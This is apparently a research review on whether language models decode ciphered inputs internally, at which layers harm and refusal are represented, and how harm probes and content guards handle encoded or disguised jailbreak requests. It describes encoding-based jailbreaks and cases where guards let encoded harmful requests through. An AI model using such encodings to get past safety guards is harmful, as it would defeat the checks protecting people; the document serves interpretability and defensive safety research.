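*ICL CIPHERS* tests whether models can infer a substitution from examples. It swaps whole tokens, so every "school" in a prompt might become "apple". The prompt contains a series of encoded texts with readable answers, followed by a new encoded text. The model has to give the answer for the new text without a codebook or instructions.

In one prompt, the film-review snippet "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations" becomes "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody", followed by the label "negative". "Swift" and "Venezuela" stand for "to" and "major" throughout the prompt, so in the review the model must label, "to embark a major career" becomes "Swift cheating a Venezuela career".

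The cipher swaps only a set share of the vocabulary and leaves punctuation alone. It pairs tokens of similar frequency so that rare tokens don't replace common ones. The researchers picked examples that contained the test text's swapped tokens, as far as the number of examples allowed. The undecipherable control replaces the same tokens but draws a new replacement each time.

The table gives accuracy in percent with 20 examples, first for the random control and then for the fixed map. Guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings for a passage, and about 50% on the other tasks. SST-2 consists of film reviews, and in WinoGrande the model picks which of two nouns fits a gap.

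| Task | Vocabulary swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| SST-2 | 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

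Accuracy was higher with the fixed map than with the random control in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Models often beat guessing even under the random control because some of the text stays readable. On the Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy gap between the two ciphers grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 points with 50. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did better under both ciphers, but its gap was about the same size.

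The paper interprets the gap as evidence that models can decode the inputs. The gap does show that models use the regularity of the fixed map, but they could do this without recovering any plaintext. If "Moody" keeps appearing in negative reviews, a model can learn to associate it with "negative" without working out that it stands for "alterations". The random control removes this clue as well. Such clues were easy to find because the researchers chose examples that shared swapped tokens with the test review.

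This shortcut wouldn't help on HellaSwag, where the answer is only the number of an ending, yet Qwen2.5's gap of 9.5 points there is the largest in the table. A model could instead use repetition, which a fixed map preserves. In one passage, a man sits at a piano, and in the right ending he starts to play it. The cipher turns "piano" into "titled" in both places, so a model can match the two without knowing what the object is.

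*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shortcut in transformers trained on arithmetic with symbols whose meanings change from one sequence to the next. One attention head copied the answer from an earlier fact that had the same two symbols in the opposite order, which gives the right answer without the model having to work out what either symbol stands for.

### Expecting a cipher token

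*ICL CIPHERS* also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, using the Amazon reviews:

1. The researchers took the 600 most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives in the example reviews. They drew 30 words to replace and 30 others to replace them with.
2. For each word to be replaced, they sampled 15 reviews containing it and made the swap. In the control, they replaced each occurrence with a random choice from the 570 other words.
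3. At the position just before each swapped word, they applied the logit lens at every layer and ranked the whole vocabulary by probability.
4. They then computed a rank difference for each layer and each occurrence:

rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of the substitute

Rank 1 is the most probable token, so a positive difference means the model gives the substitute a higher probability than the original word. Suppose "carpet" replaces "parcel", and the lens is applied at "The" in "The carpet arrived late". Early in the prompt, "parcel" might rank 40th and "carpet" 900th, a difference of −860. After a dozen swaps, "parcel" might rank 50th and "carpet" 12th, a difference of +38.

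In the deeper layers, the measured difference went from negative to positive as the model saw more substitutions under the fixed map. The random control showed no trend. The paper calls the trend promising but weak.

The lens was reading the position before the swapped word, where the model had not yet processed that word. A positive difference therefore means that the model expects "carpet" where an ordinary review would have "parcel", not that it has read "carpet" and recovered "parcel".

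A model could predict "carpet" by working out that "parcel" belongs there and then encoding it. It would then have learned part of the key, but would be using it to encode text, not to decode it. It could also predict "carpet" just because the prompt keeps using that word in similar places. The control doesn't rule this out, because no single substitute recurs as often in it.

Models can also learn a substitution from an instruction that states it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. In their main example, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then given "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the probability that the next word would be the substitute ("letter" in this example) rose from 0% to 59%, while the original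 word's probability fell from 18% to 2%. Some probabilities also rose where the instruction didn't apply. Goworek and Dubossarsky attribute this to priming, in which mentioning a word in the prompt makes it more likely. Priming alone is unlikely to explain the rise to 59%, which occurred only when the instruction fitted the sentence.

The learned substitution was easy to disrupt. After the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", a single ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the preferred completion again. An experiment that uses a word with both its ordinary and its cipher meaning may therefore weaken the substitution it is meant to measure.

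When a prompt teaches a model that "carpet" stands for "parcel", a researcher would have to look for the recovered plaintext at "carpet" or a later position. If the model decodes the word, the vector there should come to resemble the one for "parcel" at some layer, but only in prompts that teach this substitution. Whole-token swaps suit this test because the word stays in one piece, so joining fragments can't explain a delay. However, the model must override the usual meaning of "carpet", whereas a string such as "cnepry" (ROT-13 for "parcel") has hardly any meaning to override.

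*ICL CIPHERS* reports that several other methods, including Patchscopes, failed and only the logit lens worked. Patchscopes can recover a word at its own position, as it did for split words in Llama2-7B, so a success with it would have been closer to the evidence we want. Its failure is weak evidence that the plaintext was absent, because the method can fail for unrelated reasons.

### Words encoded with a stated codebook

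In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tracked the decoded words. They took questions from existing benchmarks, encoded a chosen number of words in Morse code or one of two emoji codes, and put the codebook in the prompt. The rest of each question stayed readable, and the models could write out their working before answering.

For the logit-lens experiments, they reported these scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each:

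| Model | No words encoded | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Guessing would score 0.25, so Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was close to chance when five words were encoded. We therefore can't learn much from its lens readings about how a model recovers the meaning of encoded questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a better candidate for studying this.

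At each layer, Shi and colleagues added up the lens's probabilities at the last position for each of two sets of tokens. One set contained the answer options and their wording, and the other contained the correct decodings of the encoded words. Both sets included each whole word and its opening fragments, so "water" also contributed "wa".

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models translate before they answer, because decoded words peaked at an earlier layer than answers. They also describe a second peak for answers in the last layers, close to the peak for decoded words. These descriptions are consistent only if decoded words peak more than once or the two steps are less strictly ordered than the first description suggests.

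Their written account gives the order of the peaks but no layer numbers, so it doesn't establish the layer at which meaning emerges. They plotted the same curves for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and for several Llama models, with none, half or all of the words encoded. They say these curves support the same conclusions, but they don't describe how the depth changes with model size or with the share of encoded words.

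Even the order is hard to interpret. In some of the paper's examples, the model begins its response by writing out the decoded question. When it does, decoded words will appear in the lens at the end of the prompt because they are the model's next output. The fragments add noise, since "wa" also begins "want" and "was". A control that measures the same words when the prompt gives a wrong codebook would show how much of the probability comes from the readable part of the question.

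Shi and colleagues also counted strongly active MLP neurons at the tokens of the codebook and of the encoded words. Both counts rose in the first layers. The count for the encoded words then fell steadily, while the count for the codebook rose and fell again. They interpret this as the model processing the question, then using the codebook, then decoding. But their prompt templates put the codebook before the question, and a token's activations can't depend on later tokens. The raw activations at the codebook would therefore be the same whatever question followed, so they can't show that the model uses the codebook in response to an encoded word.

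Finally, they asked another language model to describe each layer's function from its 30 highest-scoring tokens in the lens. From these descriptions they divided the network into three overlapping stages: collecting information (layers 1 to 11), solving subtasks (10 to 26) and preparing the answer (18 to 31). The narrowest range they link to decoding is layers 17 to 20, partly because the token "DataExchange" often appears there. This is very weak evidence, because a high-scoring token's name may not describe what the layer does.

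The paper's examples from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct show why a right answer is weak evidence that the model decoded the question. One partly encoded question asks which song was a top 10 hit for the band The Police. The model mistranslated it as asking which of their songs reached the charts, but still chose the right song. Another question asks which word best summarises Max Weber's explanation of the development of formally rational law. The model answered "Authority" when it wrote out a translation, which it reduced to "Which word best summarizes the law?", but when it skipped the translation, it discussed Weber and correctly chose "Capitalism".

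In the Weber example, single-pass decoding could have worked better than explicit decoding. But the model may have identified the question from the readable words and the answer options, especially if it had seen the question in training. Shi and colleagues treat such cases as possible signs of memorisation.

### How deep a lookup has to be

A simple lookup needs very few layers. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on prompts that alternate between a ciphertext letter and its plaintext, with a new random key for each prompt. If a prompt begins "q c x a" and later reaches "q" again, the network can find the earlier "q" and copy the "c" that followed it.

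Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. They need at least two layers, one to record which token came before each position and another to find the match and copy it. The trained network did slightly better than a program that only looked up pairs it had already seen, presumably because the network could also guess likely letters. Korrapati and colleagues argue that the network builds an internal representation of the key, but they measured only accuracy, and repeated copying would produce much of that accuracy.

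The lookup happens much later when a model has to match meanings. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts in which invented words label sentences. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" gets the label "bar", and a sentence about a gorgeous evening with old friends gets "foo". In models with 36 layers, about twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23 copy the type of each sentence into the position of its label. At the new sentence, heads in layers 21 to 29 (relative depth 0.58 to 0.81) find the labels whose stored type matches and copy them.

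Gao and Gao tested this by replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite type, which lowered the model's preference for the correct label by 2.87 nats (units of log-probability). They then put only the altered matching information into the original run, at the label positions in layers 21 to 29, and this reproduced 2.35 nats of the drop. Using a different sentence of the same type changed the preference by just 0.08 nats, so the preference depended far more on the sentence's type than on its exact wording.

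These heads map a meaning to an arbitrary label, as a model must when writing in cipher, so they can act only after the network has worked out what the new sentence means. A model reading cipher starts with the ciphered token, which is available at layer 1, and could in principle match it to a codebook entry much earlier. If it could recover ciphered words only through heads like these, between 6 and 14 of its 36 layers would remain to act on them, which would favour the late-decoding hypothesis. The late preference for substitutes in *ICL CIPHERS* also involves mapping meaning to token, so it is a poor guide to how late reading would be.

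### Plaintext by layer in a specialised network

Without a codebook or paired examples, a network has to infer the key from the ciphertext. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a 12-layer network to do this with random letter substitutions, and measured the plaintext at every layer. Training on about 1,500 keys was enough for the network to solve new ones, but it often made five or more errors on texts under 30 characters.

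Shen and Smith applied the network's final decoding step to each layer, much as the logit lens does. The error rate fell from layer to layer, and the output changed from frequent letters to common words and then to a coherent sentence. They also trained linear probes and compared the letter sequences in the probes' output with those in the plaintext. Single-letter counts matched well even in early layers, but longer sequences, up to eight letters, matched only in later ones.

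The early match in letter counts is weaker evidence than the falling error rate, because letter counts ignore order. "Listen" and "silent" have identical counts, and any two long passages of English have similar ones, so a probe could score well by producing typical English letters in the wrong places. The error rate compares the characters position by position.

In *ALICE*, the depth at which plaintext emerges depends on whether one looks for letters, words or whole sentences. A chat model might recover plaintext just as gradually, but its depths could be very different, because *ALICE* reads single letters, lets every position use all the text on both sides of it, and was trained only to output plaintext.

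## The depth at which harm and refusal are represented in plain text

Whether a model decodes a harmful request too late to refuse it depends on which layers normally detect harm and turn it into a refusal. Decoding will almost always be too late if those layers all lie in the first tenth of the network, but rarely if some lie three-quarters of the way up. Studies of readable prompts have reported both depths, even in the same model, because they measured different things. Most of the layer numbers date from 2024, and work from 2025 and 2026 has changed how to interpret them.

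### Separation in the first few layers

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two simple classifiers to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones using the activations at each layer. One was linear, and the other was a neural network with 100 hidden units. The activations came from language models in five families, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

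The researchers applied the classifiers to the last token of the prompt. In a chat model this token normally belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers around the user's message, so it is the same for every request. Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy was close to 80% after one layer and passed 95% after a few more.

In the first layer, the last position gets all its information about the request from the embeddings at other positions, and each embedding depends on a single token. The last position can therefore represent which words the request contains, but very little about how they fit together. Style may also have helped distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary requests, while the harmful ones came from existing public collections.

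The measured depth also depends on the classifier. In a harder three-class test, where guessing would score 33%, the small neural network reached 97.8% after the first layer of Mistral 7B v0.1. The linear classifier scored 39.1% at that layer and needed three more layers to pass 95%.

Base models, which have had no safety training, gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones in pretraining, and that safety training connects this distinction to a refusal. They used the logit lens to look for this connection. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, approving or negative words appeared around layers 16 to 24 and then gradually became the opening words of the reply. The base version showed no such pattern.

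Chat models with more uniform words in these middle layers also complied less often with prompts designed to get around their safety training. The correlation was −0.81, but it was measured on only seven models.

### The "safety layers"

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, put the separation later. They compared activations instead of training a classifier. Every prompt ended with the same template text, so the vector at the last position started out identical. At each layer, they measured the angle between the vectors for an ordinary request and a harmful one, then subtracted the angle for two ordinary requests. In four chat models, the average difference was close to zero in the first layers, grew in the middle layers and then levelled off.

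The base versions of three of these models showed no noticeable gap at any layer. Li and colleagues infer that models can't distinguish harmful requests before safety training. This seems to contradict the classifier results, but both measurements can be right, because a few very large entries can dominate the angle between two vectors, while a classifier can detect a difference in a small entry. Safety training may enlarge a small existing difference until it noticeably changes the angle.

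To find the boundaries of the safety layers, the researchers multiplied the weights in a block of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused. Llama-2-7B normally refused 169. Scaling up layers 6 to 14 by 15% raised this to 297, more than any other block they tried. In Phi-3-mini, scaling down layers 11 to 15 by 20% had the largest effect, lowering refusals from 270 to 149.

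These boundaries are less exact than they look. When the Llama block started at layer 5 instead of layer 6, refusals dropped from 297 to 189. If layer 5 had nothing to do with safety, adding it to the block should have made little difference. Scaling a layer probably also disturbs other computations, some of which could affect refusals.

A training experiment gives better evidence that these layers matter. Further training often weakens a model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. After such training, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 5.77% to 44.42%. When Li and colleagues kept the safety layers fixed during training, the share rose only to 9.62%. Keeping other blocks of layers fixed did not preserve the refusals.

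Li and colleagues propose that early layers register the form of a sentence, the safety layers detect harmful intent, and later layers work out the meaning more fully. This order would favour the late-decoding hypothesis, because the model would check for harm before it had fully understood even a plain request. They found that early layers attended mainly to words such as "how" and "the", while later layers attended mainly to the key phrases. They also copied the upper half of the Llama-3-8B chat model into the base model, which then answered questions better but still did not refuse harmful ones. However, attention shows where a layer reads from, not what it computes, and detecting harmful intent must require some understanding of the sentence.

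### Disguised requests

A question about gardening differs from a harmful request in topic as well as in harm. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduced the difference in topic by having GPT-4 rewrite each harmful request as a safe one with similar wording, for example by changing "steal" to "protect" in a question about personal information. In Llama-2-7B, three types of probe approached 99% accuracy at telling the harmful requests from the safe ones from about layer 10, a relative depth of 0.31.

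In the three-class test by Zhou and colleagues, a linear classifier reached 98% at layer 2 of the same model. The probes in *JailbreakLens* may have needed more layers because its prompts are worded similarly, so neither topic nor general style would help much. But a probe could still classify a prompt from a single verb, so layer 10 isn't necessarily where the model recovers the meaning of the whole request.

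He and colleagues then applied their probes to jailbreaks produced by seven methods. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. In Llama-2-7B, they classified some of these as harmful by the final layers, but classified others, including prompts that recast the request as a different kind of task, as safe at every layer.

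The prompts that the probes classified as safe in early layers and harmful in later ones resemble what the late-decoding hypothesis predicts for encoded text. However, the researchers trained the probes on plain requests, and a probe may classify an unfamiliar prompt as safe only because it lacks the features of the harmful examples. A useful control would be to test harmless requests in the same disguises. If their classifications also moved toward "harmful" in later layers, the probes would be reacting to the disguise.

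Zhou and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about early layers, arguing that harmful requests are still detectable there when disguised. Their classifiers separated ordinary, harmful and disguised requests within a few layers. But because disguised requests had their own class, the classifiers could identify them by their unusual appearance alone, without detecting the harmful request inside.

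In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on jailbreak prompts from the start, using 3,600 examples for training and 400 for validation. Accuracy fell as low as 76% in shallow layers and peaked at 93% in later ones. Accuracy rose more slowly than in the 2024 studies, which suggests that harm is harder to detect in early layers when the wording hides it. However, the 2024 studies used plain requests, and the data differ too much for a direct comparison.

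*NeuroBreak* presents a visual tool for security researchers and includes a case study of Llama-3-8B. Probe readings for successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks were similar in the early layers and diverged in the middle ones. The expert using the tool chose layer 11 (0.34) as a critical decision point. Switching off one group of neurons there moved examples toward the probe's decision boundary, which supports the choice, but the expert did not run the same test on every layer.

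### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The three studies from 2024 all read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. A pattern at this token could mean that the request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse, and the two are hard to tell apart because chat models refuse most openly harmful requests. Some of the probes in *JailbreakLens* may have detected the coming reply. When He and colleagues converted their probe directions into words, two of the three probe types gave "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" at the harmful end, words that would open a reply rather than describe a request.

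Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction in the residual stream that strongly controlled whether the model refused, whatever the request. They computed candidate directions at many layers and template tokens, then kept the most effective one that met their conditions.

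The chosen layer varied widely. In Llama-2-70B it was layer 21 of 80, a relative depth of 0.26, while in the similarly sized Qwen-72B, which also has 80 layers, it was layer 62 (0.78). The median depth was 0.56. Depth showed no consistent pattern even within the Llama 2 family, where it was 0.44, 0.65 and 0.26 for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The direction came from the last token in nine models, the second-to-last in one and the fifth-to-last in three.

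These are the depths at which the researchers found the most effective vector, which may not be where refusal first appears. Neighbouring layers may have worked almost as well. The researchers also excluded the top fifth of each network from the search, to avoid directions that only encode the first word of a refusal, so they could not have found a depth above 0.8.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the models' mistakes to separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. For example, Llama-3-8B refused the harmless question "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" If the activations for such a question resemble those for other harmless questions, they reflect harmfulness, and if they resemble those for other refused requests, they reflect refusal.

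In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the wrongly refused questions mostly resembled harmless ones at the last token of the user's message, but resembled requests that the model refuses at the last token of the template. Harmful requests that the models had answered showed the reverse pattern. At the template token, the refusal pattern emerged in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but not until later layers in Llama 2.

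Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction for each signal and added it to the activations for harmless requests, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-8B, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 (94%), and the refusal direction at layer 11 (100%). The harmfulness direction also worked best at layer 9 in Llama-2-7B, and at layer 13 in Qwen2-7B. In those two models it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, so a stronger harmfulness signal isn't always enough to make a model refuse.

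To test whether the harmfulness direction represented harm, the models were asked whether a request could cause harm and told to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model toward a negative reply without changing its assessment of the request.

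The results for Llama-3-8B suggest that the model first assesses harm at the end of the message, and that attention then carries the result to the template, where it becomes a refusal. If the message were encoded, the template would still be readable, and only the harm assessment would have to wait for decoding. But Zhao and colleagues did not trace the transfer between the two tokens or study what individual layers do, and the best results are only two layers apart.

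They also found that some jailbreak disguises weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the request look harmless at the end of the message as well. These scores are averages over all layers, so they don't show at which layer either signal appeared. They do show that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, even when the text is readable.

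Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model can't do. But pushing the model along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which the paper attributes to a shared core of features. The layer that works best for one direction may therefore not be the best for another.

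Researchers still choose the token separately for each model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth-to-last in Llama-3.1-8B. It computes the direction by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. This targets refusal more directly than the earlier comparison of harmful with harmless requests, although refused prompts will tend to be more harmful.

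### Trigger words and phrasing

Even a probe that predicts harm rather than refusal may rely on superficial clues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful and ordinary requests, then tested them on harmful requests from a new source. The table gives the percentage classified correctly, first for data like the training data and then for the new requests.

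| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 → 24.0 | 99.7 → 38.4 | 99.6 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 → 23.3 | 99.6 → 31.7 | 99.5 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 → 32.5 | 99.9 → 46.0 | 99.6 → 43.4 |

The new test set contains only harmful requests, so the second number in each pair is the share that the probe caught. The misses don't seem to come only from a cut-off that is wrong for the new data, which can make a probe miss many harmful requests even if it still ranks them above ordinary ones. The last-layer probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% of the new harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary requests from another new source. Some of what it learned carried over, but much less than one would expect from its 99.5%.

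To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless but keep the grammar, producing sentences such as "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the phrasing of the harmful requests in these collections.

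They also relied on individual words. They flagged harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful 40% to 80% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, usually scored above 95% on data like its training data. That result makes high accuracy in the first layer much less impressive.

The models judged harm much better than the probes did. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The objection therefore applies to what probes detect and does not settle how the models represent harm.

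The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured at the end of the message handled alarming vocabulary better. A detector based on it correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless questions that the models had wrongly refused. But Zhao and colleagues drew their harmless training examples from a pool that included other questions of the same kind, so the detector could have learned to discount words such as "kill". They also note that the detector can fail on requests unlike its training data.

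### What encoded text removes

In ROT-13, "How to kill a Python process" becomes:

`Ubj gb xvyy n Clguba cebprff`

The first layer receives no token for "kill" and none of the familiar phrasing. A plaintext-fitted probe that relies on those clues should fail in the early layers, even if the model decodes every word by layer 12. Its failure would show that the clues were missing, not that the model had missed its chance to assess the request. (How such probes actually score on encoded prompts is a separate question.)

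A probe's success at a later layer would also be ambiguous. If the model recovers the word "kill" at layer 12, a probe that relies on alarming words might respond even if the request is harmless. That response wouldn't show that the model had assessed the whole sentence. Researchers can test for this by also encoding harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Refusals may depend on some of the same clues. The refused question about severing employment suggests that a single word can sometimes trigger a refusal. Encoding would remove that trigger from the early layers, so refusals could become less frequent even if the model recovered the request's meaning early enough to refuse.

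Much of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at layers 0 to 2 probably comes from vocabulary and style, which the model can't use in encoded text before decoding. That separation is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether the model represents harm later when text is encoded. Requests with matched wording, as in *JailbreakLens*, give a fairer baseline.

### A range of depths

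Estimates for Llama-2-7B alone range from the first layer to layer 24. Classifiers that can use vocabulary give the earliest estimates. Experiments that change the network's weights or activations mostly give estimates between 0.2 and 0.5 of the network's depth, though some refusal directions are much higher. The logit lens gives the latest estimates for Llama-2-7B because it shows the reply being formed.

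None of these depths is *r*, the last layer at which information about harm can still cause a refusal. The layer where adding a harmfulness direction works best may be much earlier than the last layer where it works at all. The *SafeDepth* results suggest that layers after the one where a probe detects harm can still matter. To estimate *r*, a researcher could add the harmfulness direction at successively later layers and record the last one at which it still causes a refusal.

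The table uses each paper's own layer numbering, which starts at 0 in some papers and at 1 in others. This difference changes the relative depth by about 0.03 in a 32-layer model.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Simple classifiers pass 95% in the three-class test | 0–2 | 0.00–0.06 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe scores 97.9% on familiar data but 23.3% on new harmful requests | 1 | 0.03 | Wang and colleagues |
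| Llama-2-7B | Strengthening this block raises refusals most | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 | Li and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | Weakening this block lowers refusals most | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | Adding the harmfulness direction causes most refusals | 9 | 0.28 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B | Adding the harmfulness direction causes most refusals | 13 | 0.46 | Zhao and colleagues |
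| Llama-2-7B | Probes approach 99% on requests with similar wording | about 10 | 0.31 | He and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Adding the refusal direction causes most refusals | 11 | 0.34 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Expert's choice of decision point for jailbreaks | 11 | 0.34 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Source of the selected refusal direction | 14 | 0.44 | Arditi and colleagues |
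| 13 chat models | Source of the selected refusal direction | 10–62 | 0.26–0.78 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Logit lens shows approving or negative words | 16–24 | 0.50–0.75 | Zhou and colleagues |

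## Harm detectors trained on plain text and tested on encoded text

Several studies have applied harm probes trained on readable requests to encoded requests without retraining them. *Unread or Unenforced?* is the closest to our question. In it, Zhang and colleagues tested the content guards Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 19 encodings, searching every layer for signs that the guards had recovered harmful content. Many of their findings concern how easily such a search produces false positives.

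### Unrepresented and unenforced content

When a guard lets an encoded harmful request through, it may have failed to recover the content, or it may have recovered it and still classified the request as safe. Zhang and colleagues call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure, and point out that they need opposite remedies. Further training on verdicts could fix a policy failure but not a capability failure, because in a capability failure the guard's activations contain no information about the content on which to base a better verdict. The share of requests that a guard blocks doesn't show which failure occurred.

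The researchers tested 19 encodings with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Twelve were ciphers or number formats, including base64, ROT-13, two other Caesar shifts, Atbash, Vigenère and Morse code. Two reversed the order of the words or characters. The other five changed only how the text is stored or displayed, for example by using look-alike letters from other alphabets or inserting invisible "zero-width" characters. A short readable line named the encoding but didn't ask the guard to decode anything.

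Both guards have 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the input to each layer for two tokens, the last of the encoded text and the last of the whole prompt, which gave 64 combinations of layer and position. For each combination, they trained a linear probe on the plaintext prompts and computed its AUROC on the encoded versions. They report the highest of the 64 scores for each encoding but not the layer it came from, so the study does not show at what layer the meaning emerges.

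The researchers read the guard's verdict from the same forward pass by comparing the scores of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at the exact position where the guard outputs one of them. Llama Guard 3 outputs two line breaks before its verdict, and when the researchers compared the labels one step too early, a guard that blocks almost everything appeared to block nothing.

Together, the probe and the verdict sort each request into one of these outcomes:

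| | Guard blocks the request | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | Represented and enforced | Represented but not enforced |
| Probe detects no harm | Possibly a reaction to the format | Apparently not represented |
| Probe is unreliable for this encoding | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

The bottom row matters most for ciphers. If the researchers had treated an unreliable probe as detecting no harm, they would have reported capability failures they never observed.

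### False signs of decoding

Zhang and colleagues first ran a standard significance test. They shuffled the "harmful" and "harmless" labels of the encoded prompts 200 times and recorded the highest of the 64 scores each time. If the score with the true labels was higher than almost all the scores with shuffled labels, the probe had detected a genuine difference between the two groups. By this test, the probes worked on 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard.

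However, the harmful prompts were also longer, averaging 86.0 characters compared with 73.8 for the harmless ones. Length alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654, and encoding the prompts doesn't remove the difference. When the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, 6 and 7 encodings remained.

They then compared each score with the scores for encodings that the guards probably couldn't read. A guard can only give verdicts, so they asked related chat models to write out the plaintext instead, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Llama Guard 3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for WildGuard. The Llama model recovered no messages in 12 of the encodings, and the Mistral model recovered none in 14. An encoding counted as readable if it scored at least two standard deviations above the average for these encodings. Four encodings per guard met this threshold.

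This comparison removed the study's most striking result. On one Caesar shift, the probe appeared to detect harm in 77 of the 100 harmful requests while Llama Guard 3 blocked none of them, which looked like clear evidence that the model represented the harmful content but didn't act on it. But the related chat model couldn't decode a single message in that cipher, and the probe scored barely higher on it than on the other unreadable encodings. Zhang and colleagues warn that a false positive would show the same pattern as the most publishable finding, a high rate of apparent decoding with no blocking.

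The last problem was that the probe had already seen the prompts in plain text. If a probe for complaints learns that a message about Nora's violin is a complaint, it could classify the ROT-13 version correctly by recognising Nora and the violin, even if the network hasn't recovered the complaint itself. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and one more encoding failed for Llama Guard 3.

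| Requirement, added to those above it | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Beats labels shuffled among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Beats the encodings that the related chat model can't read | 4 | 4 |
| Still does so on prompts the probe hasn't seen | 3 | 4 |

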